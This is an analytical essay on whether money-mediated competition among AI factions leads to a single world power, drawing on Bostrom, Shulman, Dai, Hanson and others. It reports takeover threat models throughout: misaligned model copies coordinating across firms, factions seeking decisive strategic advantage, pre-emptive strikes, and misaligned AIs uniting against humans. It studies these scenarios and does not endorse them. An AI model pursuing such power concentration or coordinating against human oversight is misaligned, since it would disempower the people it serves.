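# Whether competition for money among AI factions ends in a single power

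## What it would mean for competing AI factions to consolidate

Writers on the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many powers it will leave in charge of the world. Some expect a single AI system, or a single group commanding such systems, to control everything that matters. Others expect many AI systems of roughly comparable strength to keep trading and competing, with none able to command the rest. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) calls the first view monotheism and the second polytheism. It observes that most discussion, at least until recently, assumed the first, either because writers expected one system to improve itself too fast for anyone to catch up or for no stated reason.

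Much of that debate concerns sudden technical leads and outright attacks, but money-mediated competition could lead to the same result. AI systems that earn, invest, hire and buy under enforced property rights could end with one of them owning nearly everything, without any theft or violence. Economists have long studied versions of this competition among firms, families and countries, and some of their findings apply to AI systems. How much applies depends on what counts as a competitor and what the winner has won.

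### What counts as a faction

A faction is a group of AI systems, with or without human owners, that acts on shared goals and controls its own capital. All the running copies of one model could form a faction if they pursue the same goals and pool their earnings. So could a company that AI systems manage and staff, whoever owns the shares. A rich person or a state with a staff of obedient AIs is also a faction, and its goals are the owner's.

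Counting companies is a poor way to count AI factions. Suppose ten companies in ten industries each hand their management to a copy of the same misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. If all the copies aim at the same state of the world, none of them gains by beating the others, and each has good reason to steer contracts, loans and information to the rest. *Paths to singleton*, which tries to sort the arguments about how many AIs will hold power, assumes that agents with the same utility function (a ranking of outcomes by how much the agent values them) will coordinate well enough to count as one agent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a looser standard in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), where individuals and cultures that came to accept fundamentally the same values would make up a single "agency" in his broad sense, even if nobody arranged a merger.

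That assumption is a strong one, because two copies of a model can share every parameter and still have different goals. Ten copies that each obey a different owner are ten factions. So are ten copies that each try to increase their own company's bank balance, because each copy is trying to enrich a different company. The copies share a goal only if it doesn't depend on who achieves it, such as having more of some product in the world regardless of who sells it. Even then, they need some way to recognise each other and to cooperate without an auditor or a regulator stopping them. Ten companies running one misaligned model may therefore be one faction, but counting companies isn't enough to tell.

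### Sales, ownership and control

Three kinds of concentration are easily confused. A faction can take a large share of sales in one market. It can own a large share of the world's capital (its factories, data centres, land and financial claims). Or it can control others, meaning that it can make them do what they would otherwise refuse to do and stop them from doing what they would otherwise choose.

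A firm can have a monopoly on an indispensable product without having much wider power. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) cites ASML to show why no country is self-sufficient. If the United States were cut off from trade, it would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could make more chips. This gives ASML real leverage, but the firm owns only a tiny share of the world's capital and needs the Dutch government's permission to ship those machines to China.

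Owning enough to dominate an economy also doesn't guarantee control, because wealth on that scale attracts those with armies. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the risk of confiscation in a comment on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have many of its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's without serious repercussions.

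Some terms in this field cover only the economic half of the problem. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses its title phrase for a regime in which AI capability, deployment and investment reinforce each other until a follower can no longer contest the leader's position. A follower that has lost this race for output may still have courts, a tax authority and an army.

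### One power, a few, or many

The strongest outcome is a single power, usually called by Bostrom's term, a singleton. He defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition concerns control, not ownership. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal state does.

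Competition for money needs someone to enforce property rights. If one body enforced them over the whole world and no faction could threaten it, that body would already be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, however many owners there were. He even describes a machine that might do little more than guarantee security in the background. The number of factions therefore affects who rules only if several states enforce property rights, or if a rich enough faction could capture the body that does.

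Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the lead that would make a singleton possible, which he defines as technological and other advantages large enough to permit "complete world domination" (*Superintelligence*, quoted by Forethought). *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes the more specific test of whether the leader has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. This is a hard test for a faction whose lead is in money, because its opponents could tax it, break it up, refuse to sell to it or confiscate what it owns. A faction with 70 percent of the world's capital would fail the test if it had no effective countermeasure against being taxed.

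A faction could also hold such an advantage and not use it. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, one reader suggested that the United States may have had a decisive advantage just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, and chose not to press it. Another doubted that the advantage existed, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would have survived the loss of a few cities. If people still disagree about a case that old, we should not expect the threshold for a decisive advantage to be obvious in advance.

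A multipolar outcome is one in which several factions keep enough power that none can override the rest. Raemon and Dakara, in *Multipolar Scenarios*, define it as a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. That definition covers both a world of three giants and a world of three million small holders, which would behave differently. Three giants form an oligopoly. Any two of them might combine against the third, and if all three signed a pact that none could break, they would become a singleton. *Superintelligence 17*, a later instalment of the same reading group, notes that forecasting a multipolar world, unlike forecasting a singleton, requires information about how its agents interact.

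Consolidation is a lasting rise in the share of capital or control held by the largest faction, so one good year of trading does not count.

### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the competitors' squared percentage shares. A single owner of everything scores 100², or 10,000. Ten equal factions score ten times 10², or 1,000, and a 60/40 split scores 3,600 plus 1,600, or 5,200. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized factions that would produce it, which is often easier to picture.

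| Division of capital | Largest share | Index | Equivalent number of equal factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factions with 10% each | 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| One with 40%, sixty with 1% each | 40% | 1,660 | 6.0 |
| Four with 25% each | 25% | 2,500 | 4 |
| Two, split 60/40 | 60% | 5,200 | 1.9 |
| One | 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

The US Department of Justice treats a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated and a rise of more than 100 points as significant. When two factions merge, the index rises by twice the product of their percentage shares, so a merger of two 10-percent factions adds 200. The cut-offs are policy choices. The American agencies' 2010 guidelines presumed a merger illegal only if it left the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200, and the 2023 guidelines lowered both figures (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Lawyers were still using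 the 2023 version in the third quarter of 2026, to judge by Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The formula does not show that competition fails at 1,800, and there is even less reason to think that number marks a danger point among AI powers.

The table also shows a weakness in the index. A world with one faction holding 40 percent and sixty tiny ones scores lower than a world of four equal powers, although only the first has an obvious candidate for dominance. The largest faction's share therefore has to be reported alongside the index.

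The boundaries between factions matter even more. If ten companies each hold a tenth of all capital and each counts as a separate faction, the score is 1,000. If six of them run copies of one model with one shared goal, those six are really one faction with 60 percent of capital, the other four have 10 percent each, and the score is 4,000. If all ten run copies of that model, the score is 10,000. An authority that counted legal owners would report a reassuringly low 1,000 in all three cases.

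### Scale, natural monopoly and winner-take-all markets

Three ideas from economics recur in arguments about why the biggest competitor might keep getting bigger.

Increasing returns to scale exist where doubling all inputs more than doubles output, so larger producers have lower unit costs. For example, doubling a pipe's diameter takes about twice the steel but quadruples its cross-section. With constant returns, small and large producers have the same unit costs, so size alone gives no advantage. *Paths to singleton* applies the idea to intelligence. If investing in smarter AI returned more than any other investment, and each gain in intelligence made the next one more productive, a leading project that had outgrown the available pool of capital could build an insurmountable lead.

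A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than two or more can. Large fixed costs are the usual cause. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model costs $1 billion and answering each query costs another cent. One supplier answering 100 billion queries spends $2 billion, or two cents a query. Two suppliers that split the same business spend $3 billion between them, or three cents a query, because each has paid for its own training. Whether a market is a natural monopoly depends on its size as well as the technology, since unit costs may stop falling long before one supplier has served everybody.

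In a winner-take-all market, a small lead in quality or timing wins nearly all sales. This can happen even if the winner is no cheaper to run, because every buyer can get the best product and has no reason to choose the second best. Forethought raises a version of this about outer space, asking whether a country with 60 percent of world output could grab more than 90 percent of the solar system's resources. A winner-take-all market can also change winners every year. Sales are then extremely concentrated at any moment, but ownership of capital may stay spread among past, present and future winners.

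### Whether several powers are safer than one

The number of surviving factions matters most if some of them are misaligned. If one faction wins everything, people survive only if its goals happen to allow it. If several factions remain, they have to bargain, and one that cares about people can make human safety a condition of its agreement.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue tentatively that humanity is safer if several AIs hold power than if one does, though their draft mostly models whether a first AI can attack before a second has a defence. They suppose that each new artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities that seeks power and plans strategically, has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one such system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of them survives, about a tenth will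 be advocates for humanity, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive in that case. They add that people might keep some influence even if most of the AIs are unfriendly, as small states do inside coalitions.

The expected share of friendly power is ten percent whether one AI wins or many share power. Sharing power replaces a ten percent chance of total friendly control with something close to a guaranteed friendly minority, so the argument for it depends on whether a tenth of the power would give humans much more than a tenth of what total victory would. That is plausible for bare survival, since keeping people alive would cost rich factions little. The argument also assumes that each system's chance of being friendly is independent of the others'. With ten independent systems, the chance that none is friendly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and with twenty it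 falls to about 12 percent. If ten companies run copies of one model, it is 90 percent, the same as with a single winner.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that many powers may fight, and that long, ineffectual wars could kill people who were never the target. If persistent conflict is likely enough, they say, humanity might do better to take its one-time chance on a single ruler. Bostrom makes a more general case for a singleton, which could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for space, and check evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. He also warns that everything would then depend on one power. A bad singleton would face none of the pressures that can correct a failing state today, which loses ground to its neighbours, loses people to emigration, and has better examples abroad to copy.

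Where property rights hold and factions compete only by money, war is much less of a worry. Misaligned factions with different goals might still find it profitable to act together against humans. Thane Ruthenis makes a "common-sense case" for this possibility in a post that Raemon and Dakara list. Peaceful competition can also hurt people even if no faction plots against them. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's account of a plural world with cheap substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong property rights. Wages there fall to roughly the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live. All income goes to the owners of capital, who become very wealthy, while people with only their labour to sell depend on charity or redistribution.

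## The case that competition for money ends with one power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes mostly about a single AI that pulls ahead early, but in chapter 11 he considers how one power could still emerge if several survived the arrival of machine intelligence. This would continue what he sees as a long trend toward larger political units. Possible causes include a second leap in technology and a change in how large an organisation can usefully grow. AIs might also merge by agreement, through a treaty or by combining their goals into one, but the subject here is competition and purchase.

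### A second leap in technology

If the first machine minds are emulations, software copies of human brains detailed enough to do a person's work, emulated researchers might invent an AI that can improve itself. Bostrom thinks the first power to have such an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A breakthrough in nanotechnology might also give one power that advantage.

His argument depends on the speed of research. Two projects might emerge from the first transition only a few days apart, too close for either to dominate. But by then, research might run thousands or millions of times faster than human research. At a thousand times human speed, a three-day lead equals about eight years of human research, so the same lead could let one project dominate in the second transition.

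Bostrom adds that this effect disappears if the spread of technology speeds up as much as invention does. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States. If spies and imitators also worked a thousand times faster, that gap would shrink to a day and a half, and the leader would be no better placed than the United States was in 1945. For the effect to hold, the second leap has to be steep compared with the general pace of events at the time.

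The outcome also depends on how the leader uses its lead. Bostrom discusses pre-emptive strikes and points out that digital minds with backups would have less to fear from retaliation. A faction that competes only by money would have to buy up the economy with the proceeds from selling what it alone can make. Three days is very little time to do that, though it may be long enough for an attack.

### Groups of workers with one goal

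Bostrom's argument about the size of organisations doesn't require anyone to gain a sudden lead. He says the size of firms and states depends on technology, military power, finance and culture, and that machine intelligence would change many of these at once. He admits that the changes might break up large firms and states, but says the added uncertainty is itself a reason to think a singleton more likely. That reason is weak unless one already thought a singleton very unlikely.

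His more specific reason comes from Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members will let themselves be deleted to serve the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's state when it is rested and focused, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. He expects larger gains from experiments in training, where the group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Workers who cared about their own survival would refuse to be deleted like this.

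Competition for computers would then push ordinary emulations out of the economy, without anyone attacking them or taking their property. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs to rent, someone can profit by making another copy, so copying continues until wages fall to the rent. Suppose wages and rent meet at $1.00 an hour, and a superorganism's workers each produce $1.10 an hour. The superorganism can pay $1.05 an hour for each machine and still make a profit, while an ordinary emulation that pays $1.05 loses five cents an hour.

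Bostrom extends this argument to any superorganism whose members are fully committed to one goal, even if they aren't copies of one mind. In human organisations, he argues, bureaucracy and agency problems (employees serving their own interests instead of their employer's) counteract economies of scale. Loyal AI workers would remove much of this inefficiency. They would also leak fewer secrets, since a rival couldn't poach or bribe them. A group copied from one emulated person would have a narrower range of talents than its rivals, although some copies could train as accountants and others as engineers. Bostrom notes that building a superorganism takes only a partial solution to the problem of controlling AI, because its maker must be able to give many agents the same goal, but not necessarily the goal it wanted.

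Bostrom concludes only that this is one factor that could help a singleton form, and that caution seems right to me. Shulman's market argument shows only that one type of organisation displaces another. Two equally productive superorganisms could still share the hardware indefinitely. To get from many superorganisms to one power, Shulman relies mainly on treaties enforced by joint teams of inspectors.

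### Dai's argument from economies of scale

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) presented the most extreme form of the idea in a short post titled *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work of a company's whole staff. Dai asks why companies today stop growing.

Dai gives three reasons why size is already an advantage in many industries. Large firms spread their fixed costs over more sales. Some products have network effects, meaning each user gains when others join, as with telephones. When monopolies in different industries merge, they can stop overcharging each other.

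The gain from merging monopolies is the least familiar of the three, so an example may help. One monopoly makes chips for $20 each. Another puts one chip in each computer, at no further cost, and sells 100 − P computers at a price of P dollars. As separate firms, the chipmaker does best by charging $60 per chip, and the computer maker then does best by charging $80 per computer. They sell 20 computers and earn $1,200 in total. If they merge, the computer division gets its chips at cost, the best price falls to $60, and the firm sells 40 computers and earns $1,600. The owners earn more and the buyers pay less because the merger removes the chipmaker's markup.

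By this reasoning, firms should keep merging. Dai argues that they stop because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Ten people form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or mislead each other, and a hundred people form 4,950. A company grows until these costs cancel the gains from size. Dai cites online discussions of office politics and short-termism as evidence but gives no measurements.

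He then imagines a company whose workers are all AGIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. They might be copies of one system, and they don't need an explicit utility function. Nearly all the coordination costs that come from differing values would disappear, including those of auditing staff, proving one's honesty, and losing deals because each side hides what it knows. A human division head may exaggerate costs to get a bigger budget, but a copy that shares the chief executive's aims would have no reason to. In the comments, Dai says copies of an AGI could ask each other for private information and expect honest answers. Moving information between copies would still use some resources, though he thinks far fewer. He also expects AGI groups to grow larger than groups of emulations, because AGI copies could specialise without their values diverging.

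A giant firm might still be too complicated to run from the centre. Dai, borrowing an idea from the economist Robin Hanson, proposes letting each division run like a separate company, with its own profits and losses. The chief executive would step in only where coordination helps, for instance to set efficient internal prices. If this works, a merger keeps most of the benefits of separate firms and adds the gains from cooperation.

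Dai sees no reason why, purely in terms of output, it wouldn't be best for copies of one AGI to "control everything". He finds it quite plausible that some countries will foresee this and, as soon as they can, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, which might obey a supreme leader or a small, close-knit group. Those countries would then outcompete any that refused to do the same, unless the others had some offsetting advantage.

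This prediction differs from money-mediated competition in that a government that nationalises everything has stopped respecting property rights at home. It also yields one AGI per country, so rivalry between countries would still have to produce the single power. Dai expects inefficient countries to control a falling share of resources and lose bargaining power, but not to vanish without a war. He is also wary of using theory to predict the future, as he does here. His cautionary tale is that many Western intellectuals once expected on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

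### The argument as a chain

None of these authors sets out the whole case for consolidation through competition and purchase, but their arguments fit together as five premises:

1. **Size pays.** A larger faction gets more output from each unit of capital than a smaller one.
2. **The old limits on size vanish.** AIs with shared goals avoid most of the coordination costs that stop human organisations growing.
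3. **Leaders outgrow or buy their rivals.** An advantage in productivity becomes a rising share of the world's capital.
4. **Nobody stops them.** Governments and rival factions can't or won't tax, break up or confiscate the leader's holdings.
5. **Wealth becomes control.** The richest faction can override all the others.

Dai briefly defends the premise that larger size brings a financial advantage, and Bostrom mostly assumes it. Neither asks how far the advantage extends. In the earlier example of the $1 billion model, doubling the single supplier's sales cuts its cost per query from two cents to 1.5, and doubling them again cuts it to 1.25. As sales grow, fixed costs therefore give a giant a smaller advantage over a firm half its size. The rest of the advantage would have to come from network effects and merged monopolies.

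All three writers add most to the debate by defending the claim that the old limits vanish. The claim holds only if someone can make many AIs with the same goals and keep those goals from drifting. Shulman proposes replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work.

The premise that leaders outgrow or buy their rivals has patchier support. Bostrom defends a version based on a sudden technical lead, and Shulman one based on outbidding. Dai writes of AGIs "profitably" taking over larger chunks of the economy, but doesn't explain why the present owners would sell, or at what price. *Paths to singleton* adds a condition that the others leave out, which is whether the leading project gains more by selling its advances or by keeping them for its own use. If it gains more by selling, rivals with money can buy the advances and keep up. If it gains more by keeping them, rivals can't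 catch up that way, and the leader might at some point put all its AI's effort into improving itself. A leader that expected to gain total control might do this even if it slowed its short-run growth.

*AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, a forum comment, applies the premise to today's industry and predicts that mergers and joint ventures could reduce about a dozen major AI companies to two or three, because rivals can copy each other's algorithms within six to twelve months and the winner depends on computing power. The forecast still ends with two competitors, the United States and China, rather than one.

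Shulman and Dai both argue that nobody will stop the leader, because countries compete with each other. Shulman thinks emulation economies might double in a matter of weeks, so regulation that slowed growth would quickly become expensive. If two economies start out equal and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first is four times as large after 24 weeks. Governments that had banned superorganisms might lift the ban to avoid falling behind. Dai suggests that countries limit the size of companies partly because monopolies make countries poorer. If AI makes giant companies efficient, countries would instead have a reason to allow them. He concedes that some voters would still fear concentrated power, but expects their countries to fall behind and have little say in the long run. Bostrom doesn't assume that nobody will stop the leader. He lists expropriation,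 taxation and anti-monopoly law among the dangers to a front-runner, and thinks governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believed was close to a breakthrough.

The step from wealth to control is the least argued part of the case. Bostrom notes that an economically productive AI could buy influence, services and hardware, but he argues at much greater length that an AI which already had a decisive advantage would use it. He reasons that most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, while an AI might value its second trillion as much as its first. A single agent would also have no co-conspirators to fear. Neither point explains how wealth would give an AI the advantage. Shulman asserts in one sentence that a large enough economic lead could let one power disarm the others, and Dai mostly assumes that resources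 bring control.

If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of holding given those before it, the chance that all five hold would be about 33 percent. The best reply for consolidation is that they need to hold together only once. *Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as stable once it exists, whereas a plural world can turn into one at any time. With a constant 1 percent risk each year, a plural world has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five. But the risk could fall over time. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every decade, the plural world would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting forever.

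Each step of the argument can be tested separately. Whether size is an advantage and leaders outgrow their rivals depends partly on whether larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, as Tom Davidson argues they could. Even if they don't, luck, patience and skill might still concentrate capital. The market for AI models is another test, and Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra see a tendency toward monopoly there. Dai's claim that the limits on firm size will vanish is wrong if AI-run firms also stop growing at some point. A leader can buy out its rivals only if they will sell at a price it can afford, and its wealth gives it control only if governments with armies and tax offices can't or won't prevent it.

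## The case that many holders of capital persist

Writers who expect many holders of capital to persist mostly accept that AI will make some firms and countries very rich, but doubt that any of them can get so far ahead that the rest stop mattering. The economist Robin Hanson made the most detailed case for this view in a 2008 exchange of blog posts with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

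### Innovation with many contributors

Hanson starts with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its tools help improve one another, and it keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

The nearest real case Hanson knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

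Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's inventions didn't speed up his own engineering enough to produce the next round of inventions. An AI that redesigned itself might do better. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence that an early lead in a general technology isn't enough to create a single power, but weak evidence about a technology with a much stronger feedback loop.

Hanson thinks the dispute depends on how much a system's architecture (its basic design) matters compared with its content (the many small, separable parts it accumulates). If AIs improve mainly by adding content, and developers share standards that let them trade it, the whole AI sector could grow very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson considers nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky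 objected that AIs with different designs store what they learn in incompatible forms, so one can't easily buy another's knowledge. Hanson answered that commercial developers work much harder at compatibility than academic researchers do.

Hanson adds in *The Age of Em* that the winning team would have to beat everyone else put together, including all other AIs, at innovation or theft. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that a team could do this, including that a few geniuses don't produce most research progress. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims less strongly than his wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

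Trade matters in Hanson's account because it spreads the gains from an invention. In Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016*, he says early humans displaced other species because those species could neither copy human innovations nor trade for them. Later innovators, such as the first farmers and the first industrial countries, gained a significant but not decisive advantage. Europe's need for trade spread its industrial methods abroad. That example is only partly reassuring, because European states went on to conquer much of the world, although no single one of them came to dominate it.

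Hanson restated the argument in 2023 in *What are reasonable AI fears*. He wrote that advances rarely arrive in one big lump, rarely improve abilities across the board, and, when powerful, rarely stay secret inside one project, and that an advance with all three properties would be rarer still.

Language models have since weakened one part of this case. Hanson expected intelligence to be fragmented, like the industries of an economy, so that an insight in one area would bring little advantage in others. But a new language model is often better than earlier ones at many tasks at once, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks AI abilities are much more uniform across subjects than human ones. Hanson's expectation about leads has held up better. In a January 2026 essay contrasting AI monotheism with polytheism, Millidge describes many laboratories in what looks like a close race.

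The larger gap is that Hanson was arguing against a small project that takes over within weeks. A faction that already owned a fifth of the world's capital could employ thousands of contributors itself, and would only need to grow slightly faster than the others for a long time.

### Trade and law instead of conquest

Matthew Barnett, of the AI training company Mechanize, argues that AIs can live peacefully with others without sharing their goals. An AI that cares only about paperclips can take a job and spend its wages on paperclips. A more capable AI would earn higher wages, so it could get more of what it wants without breaking the law. An attempt to seize power might fail or be discovered early, especially if it needed many allies. Fighting also destroys things that both sides could have used.

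*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes legal freedoms for AIs, so that those with unusual goals can pursue them openly and have less reason to deceive people. Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that private-law rights for AIs would allow humans and AIs to make many small, repeated deals. In their view, this changes the best strategy for both sides because an attack would forfeit all later deals, even though each one is worth little.

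Suppose a large faction earns $2 billion a year by trading with a small one, but could instead seize $30 billion of its property. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the yearly income is worth $40 billion, so trade is better. If the income fell to $1 billion a year, it would be worth only $20 billion, and seizure would look better. Trade alone therefore protects a small faction only while the income it provides is worth more than the property that could be seized.

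Barnett argues that AIs have a selfish reason to oppose any general practice of taking property from factions that fall behind, because every AI will itself become obsolete when better ones arrive. One critic objected that an AI might steal before others did, expecting its own theft to have little effect on the general practice. Barnett replied that ordinary laws deal with a lone thief, and that only large-scale expropriation requires a collective decision. This reply works if the factions facing obsolescence still have some say in that decision.

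Hanson thinks people would keep enforcing modest property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, because these rights help keep the peace, but would not enforce a system that gave almost all income to a few owners. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace such a system, and Hanson said only that he would consider writing about it.

Even if Barnett is right about conquest, his argument doesn't rule out consolidation. He thinks lawful AIs could become vastly richer than humans. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a future in which people lose much of their share of wealth and authority without violence. The same could happen to an AI faction. The consolidationists expect the richest faction to win through peaceful, lawful trade, so showing that factions will prefer trade to war doesn't answer most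 of their case.

### What comparative advantage proves

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage explains why a faction that is worse at everything can still find something to sell. Suppose faction A can make 12 chips or 6 robots in a day of machine time, and faction B can make 2 chips or 2 robots. A is better at making both, but it gives up two chips for every robot it makes, while B gives up only one. Both therefore gain if B sells robots to A for between one and two chips each.

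Suppose that without trade, each faction splits its time equally between chips and robots. With trade, B makes 200 robots and no chips, while A spends 60 days on chips and 40 on robots. B then sells 80 robots to A for 120 chips.

| | Chips | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| A without trade | 600 | 300 |
| A with trade | 600 | 320 |
| B without trade | 100 | 100 |
| B with trade | 120 | 120 |

A and B both end the year with more, and B gains more in proportion to its size. If A refused to deal with B, A would lose 20 robots a year. Even a much stronger faction therefore has a reason to keep a weaker one in business.

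But the theory doesn't predict how their shares of total capital change as they reinvest. Suppose A and B start with equal capital. Without trade, A's capital grows at 8 percent a year and B's at 4 percent. With trade, the rates rise to 10 and 5 percent. After 50 years, trade leaves B with 11.5 times its original capital instead of 7.1 times, but with only 9 percent of the total instead of 13 percent. The result depends on the growth rates, and trade can also help the weaker side catch up.

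The example also assumes that each faction runs its own machines. At a price of 1.5 chips per robot, B's machines produce robots worth three chips a day. If A could run those machines as productively as its own, it would get 12 chips a day from them. A could double B's income by renting the machines for six chips a day, and B would stop making robots. B would still own its capital, but A would be running all of it. Shulman's superorganisms outbid ordinary emulations for computers in the same way. Comparative advantage protects B as a producer only if B's machines, land or knowledge are worth less to A than to B, or if B refuses to rent them out.

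### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI has to come as a few all-purpose agents. In his view, called Comprehensive AI Services, an AI system is a service that delivers a particular result with limited resources and time. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains that most human work consists of tasks, and that one of those tasks is creating new services. Services could therefore automate AI research as well as everything else. Together, they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, though no single service would have such broad abilities.

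If Drexler is right, building the first general agent would not give a laboratory everything at once. A firm with the best chip-design service would still have to buy drug discovery or legal advice from someone else. Specialists can also improve by serving many customers with similar problems. The post cites BrainGPT, an open-source neuroscience model, as a specialist that researchers could combine with other specialists.

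Dai's giant firm with separate divisions suggests that one company could own all the services and still gain from specialisation. Drexler's view covers how AI systems divide their work, but not who owns them. A million services with one owner and one set of goals would still be a single faction. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also concedes that developers are on track to build systems that act more like agents.

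Dai says AI will make it easier to coordinate inside a giant firm. The post's better reply is that AI could also make it easier for separate firms to make deals. Personal AIs could search for trading partners, negotiate terms and help enforce contracts. AIs that could read each other's code might trust promises that human firms would not. Two laboratories might train a model on their combined data without showing each other the data, by using homomorphic encryption (a way of computing on encrypted information), although this isn't yet practical for large AI systems. If AI helps separate firms make deals as much as it helps a giant firm coordinate, the giant gains no advantage over a network of specialists.

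### Entry, copying and second suppliers

High profits attract newcomers. In the earlier example, the single supplier spent $1 billion on training and a cent on each of 100 billion queries. If it charged four cents a query, it would make $2 billion in profit. A newcomer that trained its own model and took half the business at that price would make $500 million.

The newcomer also has to predict how the leader will respond. If the leader cut its price to 2.5 cents, a newcomer with 50 billion queries would lose $250 million. Investors who expected the price cut would stay out, and the leader could go back to charging four cents.

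If the newcomer could imitate the leader's model for $200 million instead of spending $1 billion, its average cost on 50 billion queries would be 1.4 cents, and it would make money even after the price cut. Hanson expects leaks and shared standards to keep competitors close together. Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong*, also expects a decentralised world, in which no person, company or nation dominates AI. He welcomes this, though he admits that it makes AI hard to control.

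Consolidationists reply that loyal AI workers would leak fewer secrets, as Bostrom points out, and that a leader could keep its best systems for its own use, which gives imitators less to study. Hanson points out that secrecy costs the leader revenue it could have used to grow. The leader loses less if it already owns enough factories and laboratories to profit from its advances directly.

Customers may also pay to keep a second supplier in business. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that concentrating a technology in one place creates a single point of failure and a target for attack or extortion. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of being cut off by its only AI supplier, which would lose it $100 million. The company could justify paying up to $5 million a year for an alternative that removed the risk. But every customer benefits from having another supplier in the market,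 so each would like the others to pay for it. Governments can overcome this problem more easily because they can tax everyone to support a domestic producer.

### A few giants

A few giants could last indefinitely, rather than one winner or a crowd of small owners. Each would be too large for the others to buy and too useful for them to exclude. Millidge's view is close to this. He thinks the likely result is a "somewhat stable AGI oligopoly" if no AI gains a decisive advantage early.

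His first reason is that self-improvement takes time. A system that needs three to six months to train its successor can't complete many rounds before a rival a few months behind catches up. He also thinks each additional unit of resources probably yields less improvement than the one before. He doubts that a leader could earn enough in a few months to buy up all the computing power or hire away its competitors' staff.

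Millidge accepts much of what Dai says about size, and expects that a leading AGI could keep growing for longer than human organisations do. But he thinks an alliance of its rivals would stop it. He compares the situation to multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which larger empires grow faster and the weaker players unite against whoever is ahead. The players usually end up in two alliances of nearly equal strength.

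If a leader has 40 percent of all capital and three rivals have 20 percent each, any two rivals together have as much as the leader, and all three have more. This lasts only while all four grow at similar rates. If the leader's capital grew at 5 percent a year and the rivals' at 3 percent, the leader would have more than all three combined after about 21 years, so they would have to act before then.

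It is less clear what such an alliance could do with money alone. Its members could pool their research, fund a competitor to the leader's most profitable business, or refuse to supply the leader. But each member could make a large profit by selling to the leader while the others refused, and the leader could offer a high price to whoever sold first. Millidge himself notes that alliances form more easily in games, where players can communicate instantly and care mainly about winning. The members might also turn to force. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that anyone who sees a rival close to taking over the world has a reason to destroy it first. That threat might discourage a faction from trying to dominate, but carrying it out would end peaceful competition.

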